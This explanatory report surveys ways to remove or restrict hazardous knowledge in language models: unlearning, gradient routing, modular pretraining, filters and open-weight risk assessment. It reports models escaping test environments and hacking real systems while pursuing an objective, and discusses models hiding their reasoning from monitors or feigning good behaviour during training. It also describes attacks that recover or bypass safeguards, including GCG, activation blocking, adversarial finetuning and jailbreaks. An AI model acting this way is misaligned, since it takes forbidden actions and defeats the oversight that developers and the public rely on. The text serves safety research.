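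All of this depends on the autoencoder having found the right features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists several known problems, including that features can be duplicated or split into narrower ones, and that an autoencoder retrained from a different random start may find different features. Suppressing one virology feature may therefore miss others that carry much of the same information.

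### Whether finding the knowledge helps to remove it

ROME appeared to support a simple strategy of finding where a model stores a fact and editing it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing a fact's location helps with editing it. For many facts in GPT-J, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to each layer, then edited the fact in different layers and measured how well each edit worked.

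The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well the edits worked. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. The choice of layer strongly predicted an edit's success, and the tracing result for the particular fact added almost nothing to that prediction. For other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, the tracing results still explained at most a few percent of the variation in success.

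The finding undermines a method researchers had often used to confirm where a model stores a fact, which was to edit the model there and check that its answers changed. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit does not show that the place was necessary, that it was the best one, or that stronger signs of the fact make for better edits.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion by looking for a particular mechanism. Earlier interpretability research suggested that a model recalls a fact in stages. When the model processes an athlete's name, feed-forward layers in the early and middle parts of the network retrieve stored information about the athlete, including the sport, and add it to the activations. Later layers extract the information relevant to the question and turn it into an answer.

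In models with seven to nine billion weights, Guo and colleagues trained only the lookup layers to forget which sports certain athletes played. For comparison, they also trained parts chosen by their effect on the output, as in causal tracing, and trained models without singling out any part. Some of these alternatives seemed to work until they asked for the same fact in another format, such as a multiple-choice question. Unlearning in the lookup layers carried over better to new formats, withstood relearning better and had fewer side effects.

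The two results can both be true because the teams measured different things. Suppose that layer 5 looks up an athlete's sport and layer 20 turns it into an answer. Editing layer 20, or any layer between the two, can change the answer from "basketball" to "golf", so a changed answer is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact. But the lookup in layer 5 still works after an edit to layer 20, and a question in another format may use its result by a different route. Disabling the lookup blocks every route that depends on it.

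The teams also located facts in different ways. Causal tracing finds activations that are enough to restore an answer, which may include some that only pass the information along. Guo and colleagues used an account of what each stage does to look for the one that retrieves the fact. This suggests that location matters for removal, provided researchers know what the located part does.

It is hard to find where a model looks up dangerous knowledge. Researchers have closely studied how models recall a single attribute of a named person, such as an athlete's sport. Troubleshooting a laboratory procedure involves many facts and some reasoning, so it may have no single lookup stage. Gradient routing avoids the search by training chosen knowledge into a designated part of the network.

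### Forgetting or a new switch

A sceptic could object that scrambling activations leaves the knowledge in place and only teaches the model to disrupt its own processing when it detects a dangerous topic. On this view, the method is much like refusal training, except that the model outputs gibberish instead of a refusal.

Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. But they also had evidence against this. Linear probes trained on the activations answered WMDP questions only slightly better than chance. They also attacked Yi-34B with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. GCG extracted the answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

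The failed attack is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it used only two prompts. GCG also relies on calculating which changes to the prompt would make the desired answer more likely. Dang and colleagues argue that RMU disrupts this calculation by moving the activations to nearly the same vector whatever the prompt says, so small changes to the prompt appear to make no difference. The search can then fail even if the knowledge is still in the later layers.

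Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai tested the objection on Zephyr in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a research note from July 2024. They found that the unlearned model added a large, fairly constant vector to its activations when a prompt concerned hazardous material. When they blocked this vector, the model wrote coherent text again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biology and 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. With that recovery, the biology score that Li and colleagues reported would rise from 31% to about 54%.

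Much of RMU's effect on biology therefore came from a disruptive vector that could be blocked, but 29% of the lost accuracy in biology and 55% in cybersecurity did not return when Arditi and Chughtai blocked it. They suggest that training had repurposed some neurons that used to help with these subjects to write the vector instead, but their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive. The blocking might also have been imperfect, so these percentages are only upper limits on the share of the loss that the vector did not cause.

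In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues give a reason to be careful with claims that unlearning is shallow. Some tests add substantial new information to the model, so knowledge that seems recovered may have come from the test itself. This is a serious problem for tests that finetune on the forgotten subject. It hardly applies to Arditi and Chughtai's result, because they did no further training, and blocking one vector for each subject could not have taught the model the answers to hundreds of biology questions.

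Another reply came from one of RMU's creators, who answered the note by saying that their paper had mostly considered stopping users who access a model through a company's interface and can't inspect or change its activations. The same researcher was unsure whether RMU should still count as unlearning and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better description. On this view, a switch is useful as long as users can't reach it. It also has an advantage over refusal, because a jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals may still trigger the disruption when the model starts to produce the dangerous content.

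Zou and colleagues' own experiments suggest that much of circuit breaking's effect comes from detecting harmful activations. They trained a probe to recognise these activations and stop the model's answer, without changing the model. The results were fairly close to those of circuit breaking. Across five tests, the average rate of harmful answers for Mistral was 14.3% with the probe and 11.2% with circuit breaking, and for Llama the rates were 6.8% and 3.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the attacks were not designed to fool it.

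*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares unlearning to planting a backdoor, with words from the forget set as the trigger. A harmless question that contains one of these words can make the unlearned model misbehave. This would help explain why RMU damages the model's performance on introductory virology, which shares much of its vocabulary with hazardous virology.

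The choice of target vector can affect more than the knowledge being removed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with a direction associated with truthfulness. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B still lost WMDP knowledge, but they also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and has nothing to do with weapons. RMU can therefore change behavior well outside the forget set, and a less carefully chosen vector might change a model in ways that nobody thinks to test.

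### How far the methods have scaled

Mixtral-8x7B, with about 47 billion weights, is the largest model discussed here whose internals researchers changed to try to make it unlearn hazardous knowledge. Researchers tested circuit breaking and latent adversarial training on models with fewer than ten billion weights, and the feature-based methods mostly on smaller ones. Beam, by comparison, has 501 billion weights.

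RMU should be the easiest method to apply to a much larger model, because it needs only two sets of text and changes only three layers. Dang and colleagues trained with it for just 500 steps. Methods that might come closer to removal need more preparation, because someone has to train and interpret sparse autoencoders for the new model or work out which layers perform the lookup. The autoencoder approach is feasible, since researchers had extracted features from models with billions of weights by mid-2024. But finding a feature in a large model is much easier than showing that no other part of the model holds the same knowledge.

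## The case for training dangerous knowledge into a removable part

Removing knowledge from a trained model is hard largely because nobody knows all the places where that knowledge is stored. A developer could instead choose the place before pretraining, by setting aside some weights for a dangerous subject and training the model so that it learns the subject mainly in those weights. They could then delete the weights, or keep them in a copy of the model for trusted users.

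Unlike filtering, this method trains the model on the dangerous text. It may cope better than filtering with dangerous text that a classifier misses, and a single training run can produce models both with and without the dangerous knowledge.

### Gradient routing

For each text, the training algorithm calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. In ordinary training, every text can therefore adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which weights each text can adjust. In its simplest form, the rule is:

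change in weight = −η × m × g

Here g is the gradient, η is the learning rate and m is a mask that depends on the text. In ordinary training, m is always 1. For a text labelled as virology, m is 1 for the weights set aside for virology and 0 for all the others, so training on it changes only the virology weights. The model still uses all its weights to predict the text.

For language models, the procedure has three steps:

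1. Expand the model by adding extra neurons to some of its layers.
2. Train it from scratch, masking the gradients on labelled text so that, in those layers, mainly the extra neurons learn from it.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then finetune briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, a fifth of the total, stood in for dangerous text. The researchers labelled only some of these and left the rest among the harmless stories.

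Gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict tree stories than filtering whenever labels were missing, even after the experimenters retrained the models on 64 tree stories. With half the labels, the loss on tree stories rose by about 0.5 with gradient routing and 0.3 with filtering, according to the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*. With complete labels, filtering withstood retraining best, and gradient routing only matched RMU once the experimenters accounted for its general damage to the model. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

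### Why unlabelled text may end up in the same place

Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. Suppose the model has learned from labelled papers to use its virology neurons to predict virology text. When it meets an unlabelled virology paper, those neurons are active and already help to predict the text, so the loss is lower and the other weights have less to learn. The unlabelled paper may also strengthen the virology neurons, which then absorb even more of the next one.

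Finetuning tends to leave hidden knowledge in place because the weights stop changing once the outputs are good enough. If absorption works, the same property of training helps the developer, since training doesn't push the shared weights to learn what the removable weights already supply.

A comparison with DEMix in the story experiment supports this. DEMix, an older design, also gives each kind of text its own part of the network, but it runs only one part at a time. The tree part was therefore inactive on unlabelled tree stories and could not absorb them. Deleting it produced no unlearning unless the experimenters had labelled every tree story.

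Routing can also capture knowledge beyond what is labeled. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues confined learning about the word "California" to one number in the activations of 13 layers. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

They then routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the chosen neurons initially raised the loss on ordinary web text even more than on virology text. After 32 steps of repair and retraining on two virology texts, the loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on virology and only 0.032 higher on web text. Leaving the 20 words out of the calculation barely changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than those words. But 0.182 is small next to the initial rise of about 1.7, so much of the damage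 was temporary.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The original method let some layers learn from dangerous text, and one commenter on the forum post worried that this learning could spread from the chosen neurons into earlier layers. Selective gradient masking blocks updates to the shared weights in every layer whenever the text is labeled dangerous.

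The main experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights. Its training data was English Wikipedia, which came to 3.7 billion tokens, 3.7% of them in biology articles. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues reserved 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology, along with one of 32 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. They sorted the articles into three groups:

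| Articles | Weights active | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | All | Biology weights |
| A random 10% of the rest | Shared weights | Shared weights |
| The other 90% | All | All |

Training on the second group teaches the model to work without its biology weights, so deleting them does less damage. The third group allows absorption, because any biology in, for example, an article on medicine can still update the biology weights.

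To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers used a smaller model that learned children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

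965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With a removable part, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But the experimenters chose the unlabelled stories at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document. Those documents might differ enough from the labelled ones that the removable part wouldn't absorb what the model learns from them.

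The Wikipedia labels came from a real classifier, so they are a more realistic test. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each result as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

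| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A high penalty is desirable only for biology. Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did, but much less than the weak filter did. The researchers estimate masking's penalty in general knowledge at 5–6% of training computation, compared with an unfiltered model. Masking trails the filtered models in general knowledge by more, 15 to 20 percentage points, because they trained on other articles in place of biology.

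The researchers then finetuned the models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model:

| Model | Steps to recover biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Wikipedia's biology articles contain about 137 million tokens, so recovery took about two-thirds as much text as the model originally had to learn from. This is good evidence of removal, at least on this scale. The masked model may resist relearning partly because it is weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general knowledge. In that comparison, its later relearning resembled the weak filter's.

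### One model for several levels of trust

Deleting the biology weights produces the safe model, and approved researchers could use the full model from before the deletion. In the main experiment, however, the full model was also bad at biology, with a penalty of 85%. The few reserved weights had to learn the subject almost alone, because the masks stopped the shared weights from learning it from the labelled articles.

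Shilov and colleagues reduced this penalty to 30% by reserving more neurons and letting labelled biology adjust some shared weights. But the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99% to 88%. A removable part that works well when present therefore comes with some leakage.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents a method for this purpose called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds a small module to every layer for each restricted subject. On text about a restricted subject, training always updates that subject's module but updates the shared weights on only some batches, half of them in the main experiment. On general text, the researchers occasionally switched on a random module so that the model would work with or without the modules.

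They trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Switching off a module made the model about as bad at the subject as a model trained on filtered data. The removal also withstood finetuning on half a million tokens about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt mostly failed to withstand it. This was a weak attack, because it used little more than 1% as much text as the model had seen on each subject.

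With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations of subjects. Data filtering would require a separate run for each combination. Roland and colleagues also used LoRA to add each subject separately to a model trained on filtered data. The resulting model matched GRAM when only one addition was active, but its performance fell when several were active at once.

GRAM also removed knowledge better than filtering or LoRA when the experimenters discarded half the labels. Each model's score was the fraction of a full training run that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. On the forgotten subjects, where lower is better, GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. Even a model that knows no virology can score well above zero on a virology paper, because much of predicting the paper is predicting ordinary English. In an earlier experiment with story topics,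 perfectly filtered models scored about 0.65 on a topic they had never seen.

A company would also need rules about who gets which module. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, suggests grading knowledge by risk. Anyone could ask about basic biology, but questions about gene-editing protocols would require proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. Modules could enforce these rules more firmly than refusals, because a jailbreak cannot switch on a module the company has not loaded.

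Switching off a module doesn't prove that the rest of the model lacks the knowledge. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) makes this distinction for a system that adds restricted modules to an already trained model. The system mainly guarantees that these modules run only for authorised requests. The developer still has to test whether the model can do the task without them. The same applies to *FlexOlmo* (2025), where removing the news module made a model worse at writing news.

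Open-weight developers have fewer options. They can delete the modules before release, but anyone who downloads a model with its modules intact can use all of them.

### A removable part for every document

A few modules suit a short list of dangerous subjects, but Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, made about six million Wikipedia articles separately removable in a model with a billion weights. In each layer, every article used 500 shared neurons and its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000 others.

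Nothing stopped the shared neurons from learning an article's facts, but every other article also adjusted them, which tended to disrupt facts that appeared only once. An article's own selection had far less interference. Two selections of 100 overlap on average by only

100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 neurons.

The model therefore tended to store facts from a single article in the neurons selected for that article, and facts repeated across many articles in the shared neurons. Switching off an article's selected neurons removed the facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much as retraining without the article did.

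The researchers also tested a whole subject in a different model, treating the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source switched off, the model relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them. By contrast, finetuning reversed the effect of an ordinary unlearning method within ten steps.

Permanently deleting an article would be harder than switching it off because the articles share the pool. Deleting one article's 100 neurons removes 1/80 of the pool, so about 55 deletions would destroy half of it. A company that controls how its model runs can avoid this damage by never activating that article's selection of neurons, but the knowledge then stays in the weights.

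### Subjects nobody listed and knowledge that leaks

All these pretraining methods require the developer to decide before training starts what should be removable. If a new danger is discovered later, there may be no module for it. Article-sized sources only partly solve this problem. A developer could switch off every article about a newly worrying toxin, but the facts repeated across those articles would probably remain in the shared neurons.

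In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added removable parts to pretrained models, including one with 32 billion weights. They used these parts to capture an unwanted behavior, cheating on tests, as the models learned it in further training. This is the largest use of gradient routing so far, but the method can't move knowledge that a model already has into the new part.

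Ward and colleagues also call their evidence for absorption weak, although the method often suppressed forms of cheating that its labels missed. In small-scale tests, they did not see as clear a separation as Shilov and colleagues, who had found that unlabelled Spanish mainly adjusted the Spanish weights. They suggest other explanations for the suppression. For example, training may put less pressure on a model to discover new ways to cheat once it has learned one. Pretraining text is fixed, so that explanation could not account for the tolerance of missing labels there.

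The largest test on hazardous knowledge is GRAM's, which covered models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With their modules switched off, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the forgotten subjects. But Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. A large enough model might therefore be dangerous even with the module removed.

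The pretraining experiments also mostly measured how well models predicted text, and none tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Researchers don't know whether the separation would survive the finetuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. It adds that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

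## The case for leaving the knowledge in and controlling its use

If dangerous capabilities can't be separated cleanly from general knowledge, a developer might do better to leave them in the model and control how people use them. A company that serves a model over the internet runs every request on its own computers, so it can check inputs and outputs with other programs and ban customers who appear to be planning an attack. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that a developer's safeguards and testing determine whether people can misuse its AI for hacking or to make biological weapons.

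### Knowledge that helps both sides

Some gene therapies use an adeno-associated virus to carry genes into a patient's cells. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of this virus's outer shell. Although nobody had trained them for the task, its most capable models, the class that includes Claude Mythos 5, did better than specialised protein models. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same skill. A developer who removed the skill to stop that person would also take it away from gene therapy researchers.

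Computer security has the same problem. Defenders and attackers look for the same software flaws, defenders to repair them and attackers to break in. Barez and colleagues point out that detailed information about a vulnerability may be crucial to a security professional but dangerous in other hands. Whether the information helps or harms depends on who is asking and why, and no change to the model's knowledge can take that into account.

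Barez and colleagues also distinguish knowledge, which may be fairly localised, from capabilities, which combine many pieces of knowledge from different fields. Removing a capability may therefore require removing facts that are harmless on their own.

### What removal costs

In experiments, removing harmful knowledge has also damaged models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects. RMU made models much worse at introductory virology, and selective gradient masking weakened a model trained on Wikipedia in subjects related to biology. More precise methods might reduce these losses but can't avoid them where harmless and harmful uses require the same knowledge.

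Controls outside the model can also vary by user, whereas removing knowledge affects every user equally. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had filters against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of security professionals and infrastructure providers, lacked the filters on hacking. Anthropic also planned to let selected biomedical researchers use the model without the biology and chemistry filters.

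A company can change what an outer filter blocks at any time without retraining the model. Removable modules offer some of this flexibility, but only for subjects that the developer chose before pretraining.

This matters because developers don't know in advance everything they should remove. Barez and colleagues compare the problem to designing rewards for reinforcement learning, where a model often finds an unexpected way to score well and the developer has to revise the reward. Similarly, a developer may keep discovering new forms of a harmful capability. With data filtering, each discovery could require another pretraining run. Repeating unlearning takes less compute, but the damage to the model accumulates with each round.

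Removal could even weaken other safeguards. A model that knows little about security vulnerabilities, for example, might fail to recognise and avoid them.

### The argument for hard limits

Siddiqui and colleagues accept that most fundamental capabilities have both good and bad uses, but they still want developers to try to remove the worst capabilities. They treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment (making a model follow human intentions and values). Because what alignment requires depends on the context, attackers invent harmless contexts, such as a lesson for students. Capability control sets limits that apply in every context, such as never giving detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal.

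Hard limits are easiest to defend in cases like this, where very few people have a legitimate need for the answer, and much harder to defend for a skill such as predicting how a virus's shell assembles.

Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that capability control causes most of the performance loss that people blame on alignment. They cite models' tendency to refuse harmless requests, but developers usually train for both goals at once, so their effects are hard to separate. If they are right, hard limits substantially reduce performance even when they leave the knowledge in the model.

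Siddiqui and colleagues also respond to the objection that dangerous knowledge is too diffuse to remove without harming general reasoning. They argue that imperfect removal still makes the capability harder to recover, which would reduce the threat from most realistic attackers. They recommend combining controls on training data, changes to the model and safeguards around it. How much removal adds to the other safeguards depends largely on who controls the weights.

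### A model served through an interface

Outer controls are strongest when users can reach a model only through the company's own service. Fable's filters are separate AI systems that flag requests related to hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by distillation. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

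The filters are deliberately broad and send most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, so an ordinary user who wants Fable's help with biology loses about as much as if Anthropic had removed the knowledge. But Anthropic can restore that help later by narrowing the filters, which is much easier than teaching the model knowledge it never learned.

False alarms are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology questions are dangerous, and that a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will stop 99 dangerous questions and 9,999 harmless ones.

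Filters also examine the current request, so they can miss an attack split across many innocent-looking ones. To help detect such attacks, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. In September 2026, the company said it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). This shows that monitoring finds some suspicious users, but not how many it misses.

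Before Fable's release, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of requests, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the model, and the company suspended access for everyone to comply. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the order reportedly followed warnings that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that Fable's safeguards were better than those of any earlier model, and that probably no developer could prevent every jailbreak. It later restored access.

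The Center for AI Safety noted that Anthropic had considered the version without safeguards too dangerous to release publicly. Because Fable and Mythos were the same model, only the filters kept the public from using capabilities the company wanted to restrict. Removing those capabilities would have added a second barrier, and it would also help if a company lets customers finetune its models.

By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A drawback of relying on filters is that if they aren't good enough, the company has to hold back the whole model, including its harmless uses. With reliable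 removal, it might be able to release a version without the most dangerous knowledge.

Still, outer controls provide most of the protection in this setting. They can adjust to the user, they can stop harmful answers that a model pieces together from ordinary knowledge, and the company can repair them when they fail.

### An open-weight model

Someone who downloads a model can run it without any of these controls, so Siddiqui and colleagues think controlling the training data is the most robust defence for open-weight models.

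Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train the larger version of gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests and to perform as well as possible in either biology or hacking.

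The model's refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities, so the remaining risk depended on what it could do.

In biology, the finetuned model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20% on a test that asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The original model scored zero because it refused to answer. But the finetuned model remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

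Wallace and colleagues compared the finetuned gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's service. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the finetuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the two models performed about equally well on average.

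Training on hacking made little difference. The experimenters used 264 puzzles in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The finetuned model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably couldn't.

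According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the finetuned model had not reached High capability in either field. OpenAI also considered how much the release would add to what attackers already had. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. One exception was a set of troubleshooting questions about unpublished laboratory procedures, where gpt-oss clearly beat the others.

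This is a more informative test than counting refusals, but it may still underestimate the worst case. The training data was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. Wallace and colleagues also did not put back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that doing so might have improved the model further. The study therefore measures what an attacker could do by building on the model's existing knowledge, but it provides little evidence of how well the filtering would withstand an attacker who had the missing material.

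OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, another of its models. After both models were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini. This is weak evidence against filtering, because a model can learn a subject from half the usual text, and reducing the amount of general biology is different from removing the hazardous parts.

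Wallace and colleagues point out that comparing each release with existing models also has a drawback. A series of open-weight models could reach a dangerous level even if each were only slightly more capable than the last. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability, and that safe releases would then require new methods, such as ways to stop users finetuning a model for particular tasks.

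Kyle O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, has become more worried about this problem. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that the study may have presented filtering too favorably, and should have emphasized more that filtering fails to protect open-weight models from determined attackers. Such attackers can finetune a filtered model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt.

In 2025, O'Brien was less concerned about attackers who could give a model a search tool, because they could use the tool themselves and would gain little from the model. O'Brien now thinks this was a mistake that came from thinking of AI as a chatbot. Agents that run experiments around the clock help O'Brien a great deal, even though O'Brien already knows how to code. Someone who has all the relevant papers might likewise benefit from a model that can work through them.

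O'Brien still supports open-weight models, partly because independent safety researchers need them, but wants developers to invest in safeguards that withstand tampering. O'Brien thinks more aggressive filtering might work for a while, but that a lasting solution needs new science.

O'Brien's doubts are a reason not to treat filtering as a complete solution, but they don't support relying on outer controls for open-weight models, because the developer can't enforce them. If removal isn't good enough for a dangerous model, the remaining option is to keep its weights private.

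### Stolen weights

Someone could still steal weights that a company keeps private, and would then have much the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so anyone who stole them would have access to everything that Fable's filters block.

The main control outside the model is security. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve "the security guarding its model weights", according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

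Removing knowledge from a model would limit the damage if the model were stolen, but only if the thief couldn't also steal a complete version. That condition is harder to meet for companies that want to give trusted users more capable models. They could store any removable modules separately, under tighter security than the main model, but would have to load the modules whenever those users needed them.

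A group capable of stealing a frontier model may also have the data, experts and computing power to restore the removed knowledge. Removal might delay such a group but probably wouldn't stop it, so Siddiqui and colleagues' argument that imperfect removal deters most attackers applies less well to it.

### A model with aims of its own

Filters against misuse are designed to catch dangerous users, but a model could also cause harm by pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while trying to complete an objective. These incidents show that a model can do damage without a malicious user, though they don't show that the models had lasting aims of their own.

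Developers can restrict what such a model can access and watch what it does. Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. Developers can also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, though Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model might conceal its real reasoning.

They have more confidence in information-flow control, which labels each piece of information by how far the system should trust it and tracks how it affects the model's outputs. A system could then block access to a bank account whenever an untrusted web page had influenced the request. If the labels are right, this can provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's goals. But reliable labels are hard to obtain, and tracking the influence of each piece of information can take more computation than generating the answer.

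Removal could help when monitoring fails, because a model that knows little about hacking would find it harder to break out. O'Brien has proposed studying whether filtering can remove knowledge of offensive hacking without making a model worse at ordinary software engineering. The two skills overlap heavily, and programming is one of the main reasons people pay for these models, so developers would have a strong incentive to stop filtering if it made models worse at programming.

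A developer could also try to remove a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as how its developers train it and what biases its human reviewers have. Barez and colleagues explain that a model with bad aims could use this knowledge to earn higher rewards or to feign good behaviour during training. Removing the knowledge might prevent such deception or reveal how the model behaves without it. But an agent that does AI research would need much of this knowledge, and one with internet access could look up the rest.

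## Does the forgetting survive further training?

The relearning test needs an oracle for comparison, meaning a model trained from scratch without the harmful material, and building one is too expensive for a large commercial model. Without an oracle, a researcher who sees a model regain its knowledge of virology in 500 training steps can't tell whether the model recovered what was hidden or learned the subject again.

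### Finetuning on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that needs no oracle. It uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events. The experimenters make a model unlearn all of the facts, finetune it on most of them and test it on the rest. The finetuning doesn't reveal the test answers, so if the model does better than guessing, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

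The test assumes that an unlearning method hides many facts in the same way. If a model has learned to answer badly whenever it is asked for a date, training it to give some dates correctly should weaken that habit for other dates too.

Deeb and Roger also define removal strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been 1949 instead, and that the training data had said so. If an unlearning method truly removes the date, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. In terms of information theory:

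I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method, and Y is the correct answer. The mutual information I measures how much information the unlearned weights contain about Y. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

They applied the test to Llama 3 8B, using three sets of facts from its pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from unrelated MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP with the overlapping questions taken out. In each case they finetuned on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. Their measure was:

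recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after finetuning / original model's accuracy after the same finetuning

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that did little damage to the model's other knowledge.

Suppose the original model scores 75% on a test of four-option questions. The unlearned model scores 30%, then 66% after finetuning. The recovery rate is 66/75 = 88%. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that guessed every answer would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 33%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the share of knowledge that survived is (66 − 25)/(75 − 25) = 82%.

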